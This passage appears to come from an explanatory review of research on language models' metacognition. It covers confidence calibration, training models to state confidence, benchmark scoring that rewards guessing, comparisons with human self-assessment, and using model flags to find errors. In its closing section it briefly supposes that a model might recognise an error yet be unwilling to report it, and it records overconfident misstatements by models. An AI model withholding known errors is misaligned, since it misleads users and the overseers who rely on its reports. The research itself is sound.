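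The more interesting result is what the trained estimator follows. Yax and colleagues compared it with accuracy and with output consistency, which they calculated from the probabilities of the $M$ options as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model puts everything on one of them. It makes no difference which one.

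For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, trained confidence correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On arithmetic, the figures were 0.99 and 0.84. The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and the training set included harder multiplications and easy additions. The medical test covered whole fields, such as ophthalmology, that were absent from the training set. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also switched to following consistency.

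Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its track record on familiar topics much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar topics that record doesn't help, so its confidence estimate relies on how concentrated its answers are. The models learned to match their confidence to the consistency of their answers early in training, and to accuracy only later.

### A question the model reliably gets wrong

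Suppose a model trained this way is asked the Rosenblatt Award question, and the subject is far from its training topics. The table shows three ways its probabilities might be spread.

| Pauling | Sugeno (right) | Tanaka | Golden Gate | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.08 |

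In the second row, the model almost always answers Tanaka and is almost always wrong. The entropy is 0.168 and $\log 4$ is 1.386, so the consistency is $1 - 0.168/1.386 = 0.88$, the same as in the first row. An estimator that follows consistency would give the first two rows the same high confidence. A user who accepts only answers rated above 0.8 would accept Tanaka and reject the answer in the third row, which has a far better chance of being right.

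This happened in the experiment too. On the medical questions, the estimator's confidence was much too high on many questions that the model almost always got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although the model scored lower on many questions. The overall correlation was still high because a competent model that answers consistently is usually right. Consistency is therefore least trustworthy in subjects where a model has learned many falsehoods.

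Output consistency is a first-order signal, since it comes from the same probabilities that choose the answer. Yax and colleagues suspect that a model can't detect errors it makes consistently from its own internal state, because it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Gemma's results suggest this may be too pessimistic, since it rejected about a third of its wrong answers even though those had roughly the same token probabilities as the errors it confirmed. But Gemma evaluated a finished answer, whereas the models Yax and colleagues tested made their judgement before answering. Having the same models judge both before and after answering, on questions they reliably get wrong, would show how much the finished answer helps.

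### How far training transfers

Other training methods use the consistency of a model's answers to set the confidence it is trained to state. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence more accurately. For each training question, they sampled several answers and measured how many agreed with the most common one. They then looked up how often answers with that much agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure. If unanimous answers are right 85% of the time, the model learns to state 85% for all of them, including the wrong ones.

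The training worked well on new questions from the subjects it covered. For GPT-4.1 mini, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 on GSM8K and from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro. Its calibration error on GSM8K fell from 75 percentage points to 4. Its answers were about as accurate as before, so the gain in AUROC did not come from its errors becoming easier to spot.

The researchers also trained models to compare two questions and choose the one they were more likely to get right. They tested all the trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini on three sets of questions outside the training subjects, covering misconceptions, medicine and law. The table gives the AUROC of the confidence each version stated in single answers.

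| Questions | Untrained | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on ratings helped on new subjects, but much less than on the training subjects, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse. Training on comparisons did not improve ratings, and training on ratings did not reliably improve comparisons. Training on both gave the best results. The pattern for ratings was similar with Llama, but joint training made its comparisons worse than training on comparisons alone did.

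Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn rating and comparing as separate routines. If Gemma's stored judgement is typical, both tasks could still draw on the same internal state, and each kind of training could teach only one way of expressing it.

When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini to state the raw level of agreement instead of the accuracy corresponding to that level, AUROC stayed about the same but calibration error was 27 points higher. When they removed small random variations from the training targets, the number of distinct ratings on TriviaQA fell from 81 to 12, but AUROC hardly changed. Training can therefore make a model's ratings much more finely graded without making them better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

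*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to use probes to read a model's later confidence from its internal state before it solves a problem. It reports that improvements in calibration carried over between similar sets of questions, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most optimistic results on transfer. The method makes many slightly altered copies of a model and moves the model towards the copies that do best. Each copy answers a trivia question and, in a separate prompt, reports whether it knows the answer. It earns one point for a right answer and one for correctly judging whether it knows. If only the judgement earned points, a model could score perfectly by answering every question wrongly and always reporting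 that it doesn't know.

According to the published figures, Qwen2.5 3B said before training that it knew the answer to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the rates were about 71% and 31%. The gap between them, measured in the same way as $d'$, rose from 0.29 to 1.02. Park and colleagues report that the gains extended to other question sets, other languages, and made-up facts they had taught the model beforehand. The made-up facts are useful evidence because the model can't have learned from its original training text how hard people find them. But it might still be responding to how familiar the names are.

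The trained model's score was also higher than those of GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). This comparison means little because those models answered 85% and 93% of the questions correctly, respectively, while Qwen answered 51%. A strong model's remaining errors may be harder to recognise.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state a confidence that matches how consistent their outputs are, rather than how accurate they are. The paper calls this faithful calibration. A response is reinforced more if its stated confidence is faithful. Among the better responses, it is reinforced up to twice as much if the model also correctly predicts how faithful it was. After training on a single set of questions, models improved on ten different tasks, and their answers stayed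 as accurate as before.

Faithfulness is useful for learning how consistently a model gives the same answer. But a perfectly faithful model that answers "Tanaka" on 97% of its attempts would state 97% confidence in Tanaka even if that answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues add a separate reward for matching confidence to actual accuracy, which should limit this problem on questions like those in the training set.

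### Why standard tests reward guessing

Language models guess readily after ordinary training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers score models.

Some errors arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it has to have seen the date often enough to learn it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the fraction of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead.

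Most tests give a model no reason to abstain when it is unsure. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so it should guess even if $p$ is 1%. If two models have the same knowledge but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher. Developers who choose between versions by score will therefore keep the guesser. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench, gave no credit for abstaining.

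Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question. With a confidence threshold $t$, an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, and guessing pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > t$$

With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns one point, an error loses three, and abstaining scores zero. The expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points when the model is 80% confident and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 when it is 70% confident, so it should abstain in the second case.

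The argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfident ratings. A model could guess and add that it is only 30% sure, and the admission would not lower its accuracy score. The argument shows what the scores reward, but not how much they have shaped any model. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same model under both scoring rules.

There is some evidence that the scoring rule matters in practice. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on the factual questions of SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5 mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but it also answers slightly fewer questions correctly. When the instructions said that only right answers would count, GPT-5 mini guessed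 more and answered more questions correctly than o4-mini.

The researchers then gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the scoring rule in every question. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. With a three-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, but a negative score means that a model was right on less than 75% of the questions it answered. The models therefore remained overconfident even when they were told the scoring rule.

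Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, it reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximise accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule was stated and penalised errors, the safeguard improved every model's score. But it can catch an error only if the model's answers vary. A model that answers Tanaka 97% of the time would pass the check with that answer about 94% of the time.

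## How model metacognition differs from human metacognition

Researchers often describe the limits of language models' self-knowledge as a difference between models and people. Supporting this claim requires evidence about people too, because people also misjudge what they know. Few studies have given people and models the same task, and most of these studies tested models from 2023 to 2025.

### How people judge what they know

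According to an influential account by the psychologist Asher Koriat, people infer how strong a memory is from cues, because they can't observe its strength directly. In *Judgment of Learning*, Huff and Ulakci (2024) summarise his three kinds of cue. Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as whether the two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues come from the conditions of learning, such as the study method. Mnemonic cues come from the person's own experience with the material, such as how easily an answer comes to mind.

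These cues are useful but can mislead. A question full of familiar words may convince someone that she knows the answer when she only knows the topic. Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for the sense that one would recognise an answer one can't recall. It is strongest in the tip-of-the-tongue state, when a word seems about to come to mind. Ackerman notes that people in this state are usually right that they know the word.

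People are overconfident on most tasks, but less so on easier ones, and they are often underconfident on very easy ones. This is called the hard–easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) favour the simple statistical explanation that confidence follows accuracy only loosely. Suppose a student gets 90% right on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, and her confidence changes only half as much as her accuracy. She might state 80% and 60%. Her average confidence is exactly right, but she is underconfident by ten points on the easy test and overconfident by ten on the hard one.

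People can also be confidently wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often chose the pair furthest to the right. None gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had played a part. Invented explanations like those Claude Opus 4.1 gave in Ackerman's games therefore don't set models apart from people. They also don't show how well a person or model can judge their own accuracy, since the shoppers might have judged theirs well on a task with right answers.

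### Estimates before and after a task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. In five experiments, people and chatbots predicted football results and Oscar winners, guessed what sketches showed, and took two quizzes, one on obscure trivia and one on life at an unnamed university.

In the sketch game and the quizzes, participants practised with feedback and predicted how many items they would get right. They then did the task without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. The sketch game had 164 human participants and each quiz had 110. Each model played the sketch game 30 times and took each quiz 100 times.

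| Task | Participant | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
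| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

On average, people lowered their estimates after all three tasks. The models raised theirs in eight of ten cases, and only Haiku lowered its own. Cash and colleagues conclude that people learn from doing a task while most models don't. They attribute this to mnemonic cues, such as a person noticing that a sketch baffles her.

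But people might tend to lower their estimates after a task regardless of how it went. Their average estimate was about right before the trivia quiz but fell to 9.7 afterwards, below the 11 they could expect from guessing between the two options on each question. Claude Sonnet's estimate instead rose after both quizzes, which made it more accurate on trivia, where it had started too low, and less accurate on the university questions.

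The sketch game gives the best evidence that people learned something. Their average estimate fell by only 0.23 sketches, and in an early poster Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) report that the decline in people's overconfidence was not significant. But the average gap between a person's estimate and their own score shrank by 0.59, from 2.95 to 2.36. Lowering everyone's estimate by 0.23 could have shrunk that gap by at most 0.23, so at least some people must have moved their estimates closer to their own scores. The gap didn't shrink on the trivia quiz, and on the university quiz the improvement fell just short of significance, so the human advantage is clear in one of the three tasks.

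Gemini's result is the most extreme. It recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Its poor recognition probably reflects the limits of image recognition in a small model from 2024 more than the limits of models in general. Its failure to notice how badly it had done is harder to explain that way, because it had received feedback on five practice sketches.

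The models' rising estimates may have another cause. By the end of a task, all of a model's answers are in the conversation, and the experiments with Gemma showed that seeing its own answers makes a model more confident. Researchers could test this by hiding the answers before asking for the final estimate.

Cash and colleagues argue that models can't have mnemonic cues because these depend on feelings. That follows if a cue has to be felt. But a mnemonic cue could also be defined as any information that arises while answering, and Gemma's internal state just after an answer contained some such information.

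They also suggest that newer models are no better at this, since they collected their data over a year and a half and used updated models as they went. But they changed the tasks along with the models, so they could easily have missed an improvement if the later tasks were harder to judge.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Participants in all five experiments also rated their confidence in each answer. Cash and colleagues made 28 comparisons between the AUROC of people's ratings and that of the models' ratings. The models did better in 10, about equally well in 14 and worse in 4. On the sketches, for instance, people scored 0.79 and ChatGPT 0.76. On trivia, people scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

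This doesn't show that the models were better judges of themselves because, as Steyvers and Peters point out, the comparison doesn't correct for how well each participant did at the task. People got 52% of the two-option trivia questions right, while Claude Sonnet got 73%, which made it much easier for its confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Pooling the ratings also put people at a disadvantage. One person may say 70% where another would say 90%, and mixing their ratings hides how well each person separates right answers from wrong ones. On the university questions, people's AUROC was 0.52 when their ratings were pooled and 0.57 when Cash and colleagues calculated it for each person and averaged the results. All four comparisons that people won used individual scores.

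The number of model runs can also be misleading. A model that answers the same 22 trivia questions 100 times is more like one person taking the quiz repeatedly than like 100 people. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are not independent. Gemini got fewer than half of the trivia questions right and had an AUROC of 0.62, but a different set of 22 questions might have given a very different result.

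Similar scores can also come from different processes. People and ChatGPT were overconfident on largely the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.91 when overconfidence was averaged by word. On trivia, people's overconfidence was almost unrelated to any model's (correlations of 0.01 to 0.11), and on the university questions the correlations were 0.51 to 0.67. The models resembled one another more consistently, as expected if much of their confidence reflects difficulty they share.

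Cash and colleagues compared leading chatbots with ordinary people, and note that experts might be a fairer comparison. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) compared models with neuroscientists. The neuroscientists and all the models were right more often when they were more confident. But the neuroscientists rated their own confidence, whereas the researchers inferred each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to two competing abstracts. The experiment therefore shows that models have a useful signal of their own accuracy, but it didn't test whether they can report that signal as well as experts can.

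### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested whether models show the hard–easy effect. The 11 models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they got 79% of the answers right. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, and most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a test called LifeEval. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official life tables give the true probability. On average, the models stated 34% for guesses within one year, when the true figure was 10%, and 81% for guesses within 20 years, when the true figure was 92%.

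The researchers also measured how strongly overconfidence grew with difficulty. Let $D$ be the difficulty of a question, defined as 1 minus the highest probability of success that any guess could achieve. A model that guesses well succeeds with a probability of about $1-D$, so if its stated confidence is $c$, then

$$\text{overconfidence} \approx c - (1 - D) = c + D - 1$$

The slope of overconfidence against difficulty is 1 if a model's confidence never changes and 0 if its confidence falls as fast as its chance of success. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest slope, 0.05.

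The hard–easy effect therefore seems more like a weakness of older or simpler language models than a fixed trait of all of them. But LifeEval may overstate how well reasoning models judge their own reliability. They can calculate the answers from what they know about lifespans, and they may have seen the life tables in training. The questions concern how much lifespans vary, so a model can do well without being able to tell whether it remembers a fact correctly.

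Michael and colleagues took all their human data from older studies that used different questions, so their comparison can show that people and models err in the same direction, but not which errs more.

### Predicting what will be remembered

Huff and Ulakci describe judgements of learning, predictions of one's own later memory, as a uniquely human ability. In their experiment, 78 people read 22 pairs of sentences and rated how memorable the second sentence in each pair was from 1 to 10. The second sentence was one that readers tend to misread at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house". Participants later had to pick out the sentences they had seen from a mixture of old and new ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o gave ratings for the same kind of pairs, 100 times each.

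People's ratings predicted which sentences they would recognise, but the models' ratings did not reliably do so. When the first sentence fitted the second, the estimated slope between rating and recognition was 0.167 for people and 0.013 to 0.045 for the models. When it didn't fit, the slope was 0.104 for people and 0.016 to 0.044 for the models.

These figures don't rule out the possibility that the models' ratings were as informative as people's. Every model's 95% confidence interval includes both zero and the estimate for people. GPT-4o's interval for fitting pairs, for example, runs from −0.159 to 0.248.

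The tasks also differed, because the people were predicting their own memory while the models were predicting the memory of people they knew nothing about. A reader may know that her attention wandered during one sentence, which no outsider could know. Researchers could separate this advantage from any human skill by testing whether one person's ratings predict what another person remembers. For a model, the equivalent of the human task would be to predict its own later recall, for example of facts it had learned in training.

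### Acting on doubt

*MetaLoop* (Petrova, Burden and Wynne) gave the same seven tasks to 12 leading models and 460 people to compare how well they noticed uncertainty, acted on it and learned from feedback. Accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors. Most models' confidence was informative, but only one model was both well calibrated and rational in its bets.

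People and models both often failed to act on what they knew, but in different ways. People were loss-averse, meaning that they gave more weight to possible losses than to equal gains. Suppose a woman is 60% sure of an answer and can bet a dollar on it at even odds. On average, she would gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 dollars, or 20 cents. But if a loss feels twice as bad to her as an equal gain feels good, the bet's value to her is 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, so she declines it, even though her confidence may be perfectly accurate.

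Models were overconfident. A model that gives its answers an 80% chance of being right, but is right only 40% of the time, will accept a bet that loses 20 cents on average. Better calibration would correct the model's mistake but wouldn't change the woman's decision. Steyvers and Peters add that people who look over- or underconfident may be responding sensibly to the consequences of different errors.

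The one clear human advantage was noticing when a question needs clarifying. If someone asks how long the train takes without saying where she is going, for instance, the right response is to ask for her destination. Post-training may contribute to models' weakness here, since most of the benchmarks developers care about consist of complete questions and give no credit for asking for clarification. Petrova and colleagues have published only a summary of the results, without scores for each task, so it isn't clear how large the human advantage is.

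The same task may also measure different abilities in people and models. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which tested eight models and 69 people on five tasks, warns that it isn't a validated scale for comparing the two.

### Learning to judge oneself

People and models also seem to respond differently to training. Steyvers and Peters report that feedback and practice can improve people's calibration, but that there is no evidence they improve metacognitive sensitivity. Training can improve both in a language model, though the gains carry over only partly to new subjects.

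Language models can learn from experience during training and, in some cases, within a conversation. Training changes a model's parameters and can involve far more examples than a quiz. Oppenheimer suggested in an interview with Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, that a chatbot might judge itself better after thousands or millions of trials. A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so anything it learns there has to come from the text. Some models do adjust when they get feedback, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it became more selective about programming contracts. Cash and colleagues gave no feedback during the main task, so they tested only whether a model can assess its own performance unaided.

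Models also seem worse than people at separating their own beliefs from a speaker's. If a friend says that Sydney is probably Australia's capital, a listener who knows it is Canberra can still tell that the friend is fairly sure. According to Steyvers and Peters, models' own beliefs more often affect how they interpret such statements. A model with this weakness might also struggle to distinguish its own doubt from a typical person's.

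### Ackerman's claim of a qualitative difference

Ackerman writes that models' metacognitive abilities seem qualitatively different from people's. He tested no people, so the claim rests on what he expects people would do.

One reason he gives is that models judged their own reliability no more accurately on factual questions than on reasoning questions, whereas he expects, from introspection, that people would do better on factual ones. This sounds plausible, since people often notice at once that they don't recognize a name. However, he found only that the models showed no significant difference between the two kinds of question, so he may have missed a modest advantage on factual ones.

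His other reason comes from the Second Chance Game, where a model has to change an answer it can't see. Ackerman reasons that people would change at least 75% of their answers, because they would choose at random only when they couldn't tell what they had said before. The models changed far fewer. They were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, whereas people who used this strategy would be less likely to.

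The reasoning describes an ideal player, and real people may not behave that way. Someone told her answer was wrong may doubt the message, or may choose the same option again because it still looks best to her. Ackerman calls for human studies, but they would be hard to run because people may remember their first answers. He also suggests that models differ because they lack a hippocampus, the part of the brain that helps people recall facts and imagine their own future behaviour, but he presents this as speculation.

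Human data might also change how weak the models' scores look. In the Delegate Game, the correlation between models' decisions and their correctness reached at most about 0.3. The rough calculation used earlier for models assumes that half of the answers are right. By that calculation, people's pooled AUROC of 0.79 on sketches would allow a correlation of about 0.43, while their 0.52 on the university questions would allow only about 0.03. People could therefore score higher or lower than the models in the game, depending on the questions.

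### Whether models lack metacognition entirely

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further than Ackerman and write that language models "lack metacognition entirely". Steyvers and Peters, who disagree with them on several points, take a functional view and judge metacognition by how well a system monitors its performance and uses the result.

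Training can produce mechanisms that nobody designed, and these may include ways of tracking uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that models have no internal monitor of uncertainty or error, but that is hard to reconcile with the abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, which changed a pattern at least partly related to confidence. That experiment covered only the recall of facts, and it is still unknown whether reasoning models use such signals to decide when to check a step or abandon an approach.

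They also argue that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words are only a linguistic construction, not an expression of an internal signal. This is partly right, since a model playing a layman states lower confidence even though its answers are no worse. But changing Gemma's internal state just after it answered changed the confidence it then stated, and those statements were somewhat informative about which answers were right. The words therefore do carry an internal signal, though factors such as the role a model is playing can distort it.

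A model must always produce text, but that text can be "I don't know", an answer GPT-5 mini often gives. This counts against another premise in their argument, that having to produce an output prevents a model from suspending judgement. Models do answer too readily, but how readily they answer varies between models and changes with the instructions, which wouldn't happen if they were structurally unable to suspend judgement.

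Probes can predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right, even before the model starts writing it. Most of that information concerns how hard the question is for models in general, but it is still information about error. This is evidence against the claim that hallucination is unavoidable because models have no internal way to distinguish true continuations from false ones. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretrained models must make some errors, but a model doesn't have to state them, because it could abstain.

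The comparison also depends on the standard we apply to people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that human judgement is slow and biased, but say that people have a mechanism that supervises it. That mechanism works largely by inference from cues, which can fail. Park and colleagues note that psychologists measure people's monitoring by how well their reports match their performance, and that people can achieve a good match through heuristics, without access to their internal states. If relying on heuristics meant that models lacked metacognition, much of what psychologists measure in people would not count as metacognition either.

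Many researchers think that human confidence involves a separate evaluation of the representations behind a decision. Steyvers and Peters suspect that models may not make such an evaluation unless prompted to. They may be underestimating some models, since Gemma had evaluated its answer before it processed the request for a rating.

The evidence strongly suggests that models have some metacognition in the functional sense, but it can't settle the whole dispute. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that their concern would remain even if a model's answers were accurate and well calibrated. They argue that judgement also requires perception, motives and a stake in the consequences, and that no measure of confidence could show that a model has those.

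## What this means for relying on models to flag their own errors

If a model could flag its own errors, a person would only have to check the answers it flagged. To flag its errors, the model needs a signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and it has to convey that signal in its reports. A given level of confidence also has to mean the same thing from one context to the next, and the model has to act on its confidence.

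Current models partly meet each of these conditions. The signal exists, but it is moderate and mostly reflects how hard a question is for models in general. Stated confidence loses some of this signal because it clusters on a few high numbers. Playing a role or seeing its own earlier answer can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Models act on their confidence fairly consistently when a prompt gives them an explicit choice, but less consistently when it doesn't. A model could also recognise an error but be unwilling to report it.

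### How much work the flags save

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and flags 50 of the wrong answers and 135 of the right ones. These rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.68, which is ordinary for the models in earlier sections. A reviewer who reads the 185 flagged answers catches 50 errors, or one for every 3.7 answers. If she read 185 answers at random, she would catch only 18 or 19. But 50 of the 815 unflagged answers are also wrong, an error rate of 6.1%. That is lower than the original 10%, but probably still too high to trust those answers without checking them.

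Now suppose a more accurate model gets only 10 of the 1,000 answers wrong, but flags right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

| | 100 wrong answers | 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 50 | 5 |
| Right answers flagged | 135 | about 149 |
| Answers read per error caught | 3.7 | about 31 |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 6.1% | 0.6% |

If $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong answers that the model flags and $f$ the share of right answers that it flags, then

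$$\text{answers read per error caught} = 1 + \frac{(1-e)\,f}{e\,h}$$

As $e$ gets smaller, false alarms take up more of the reviewer's time, even though the model is as good as before at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error she reads, which may be optimistic if 30 of every 31 flagged answers are correct.

### Why confident errors set the limit

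The reviewer could catch more errors by having the model also flag answers it is only slightly unsure of. If the model's confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong ones, she would have to read about 630 of the 1,000 answers to catch 90 of the 100 errors, and about 910 to catch 99. Catching the last few errors takes so much reading because the model is as confident in them as in most of its right answers.

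Errors are harder to find when many answers share the same confidence rating. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 wrong answers and 700 of its right ones are all rated 100. Neither a cutoff nor recalibration can separate the two groups, so a reviewer has to read all 740 answers to find the 40 errors. A survey by Liu and colleagues cites evidence that models produce highly confident falsehoods across many tasks, and that reasoning models can reinforce an error while reflecting on it.

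Whether the remaining errors matter depends on how much harm they do. Suppose missing an error is as bad as having to read $c$ answers. An answer is then worth reading if its chance of being wrong is above $1/c$. In the first example, 27% of the flagged answers are wrong, so they are worth reading if $c$ is above 3.7. The unflagged answers are worth reading only if $c$ is above 16.3.

The flags therefore affect what she should read only if catching an error is worth reading between 3.7 and 16.3 answers. Below that range she should read nothing, and above it she should read everything. For the more accurate model, the range is from about 31 to 169. Catching a wrong label on a film review may well be worth less than either range, and catching a wrong drug dose is probably worth far more. For drug doses, she can still use the flags to decide which answers to read first, but not which ones to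 skip.

### Medical questions

Griot and colleagues (2025) argued that language models lack the metacognition that reliable medical reasoning requires. They used MetaMedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, some of which are missing the right answer from the options and others of which are unanswerable. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) describes a new test of two OpenAI models on 1,373 MetaMedQA questions.

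| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56% | 85% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 91% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing answers it recognised | 19% | 68% |
| Unanswerable questions it recognised | 26% | 56% |

GPT-5.5's confidence is quite a good flag for its errors. On the bell-curve assumption, a reviewer who accepted false alarms on 15% of the model's right answers would catch about 60% of its roughly 207 errors, reading 2.4 answers for each error caught. Describing this model as lacking metacognition therefore seems too strong. However, GPT-4.1 nano is very small, so comparing the two models doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from size and how much from newer training.

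The last two rows of the table are more worrying. GPT-5.5 failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was high. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar weakness in 2022, when their largest model avoided "none of the above" even when that was the correct answer. Real medical questions often leave out something important, so a model that answers them anyway may do more harm than its AUROC suggests.

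Calibration can also differ between branches of medicine. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. Average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions, where accuracy was highest, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where it was lowest. The cause may be the difficulty of the questions, which the researchers didn't control for, since a model that stated much the same confidence in every specialty would produce this pattern.

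Boie and colleagues mistakenly write that a calibration error of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong decision in ten. A model that is always right and always states 90% confidence has the same calibration error. But their advice to measure calibration separately for each specialty seems sound. Measuring accuracy is not a substitute, since Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy of the six models (90.4%) but ranked fifth for calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best calibration with an accuracy of 88.6%.

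Some models give most of their answers the same high confidence rating. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that Grok rated 69% of its answers 10 out of 10 and that GPT-4o mini rated 84% of its answers 9. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124 for the models in that study, which are older than GPT-5.5. If a clinic had sent only answers rated below 8 to a doctor, the doctor would have reviewed few of these answers.

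### Programming tasks

Ideally, a model working as an agent on a long task would warn its user before spending hours on something it can't do. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them, and told them that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated how many tasks it would solve, although most were better than chance at predicting which ones. More capable models were not generally better at this, except among the Claude models.

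The contracts experiment described earlier used a selection of these tasks, drawn only from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, to give every model a 50% chance of success. A model could therefore have chosen perfectly by recognizing which tasks were hard for all the models. The models fell well short of that, and they might do worse still on tasks that one model can do and another can't.

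In a third experiment, ten models tried to fix problems in real software, using up to 70 tool calls (commands or scripts) for each of 499 tasks. After every call, they estimated their chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the code. GPT-4o was the only model that became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better in their estimate after submission than in their first one. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

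The Sonnet models' estimates became more informative at first, partly because the models quickly grew confident on tasks they went on to solve. But they also slowly grew more confident on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps their estimates were less informative than at the start. Several of the models gave markedly better estimates when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted.

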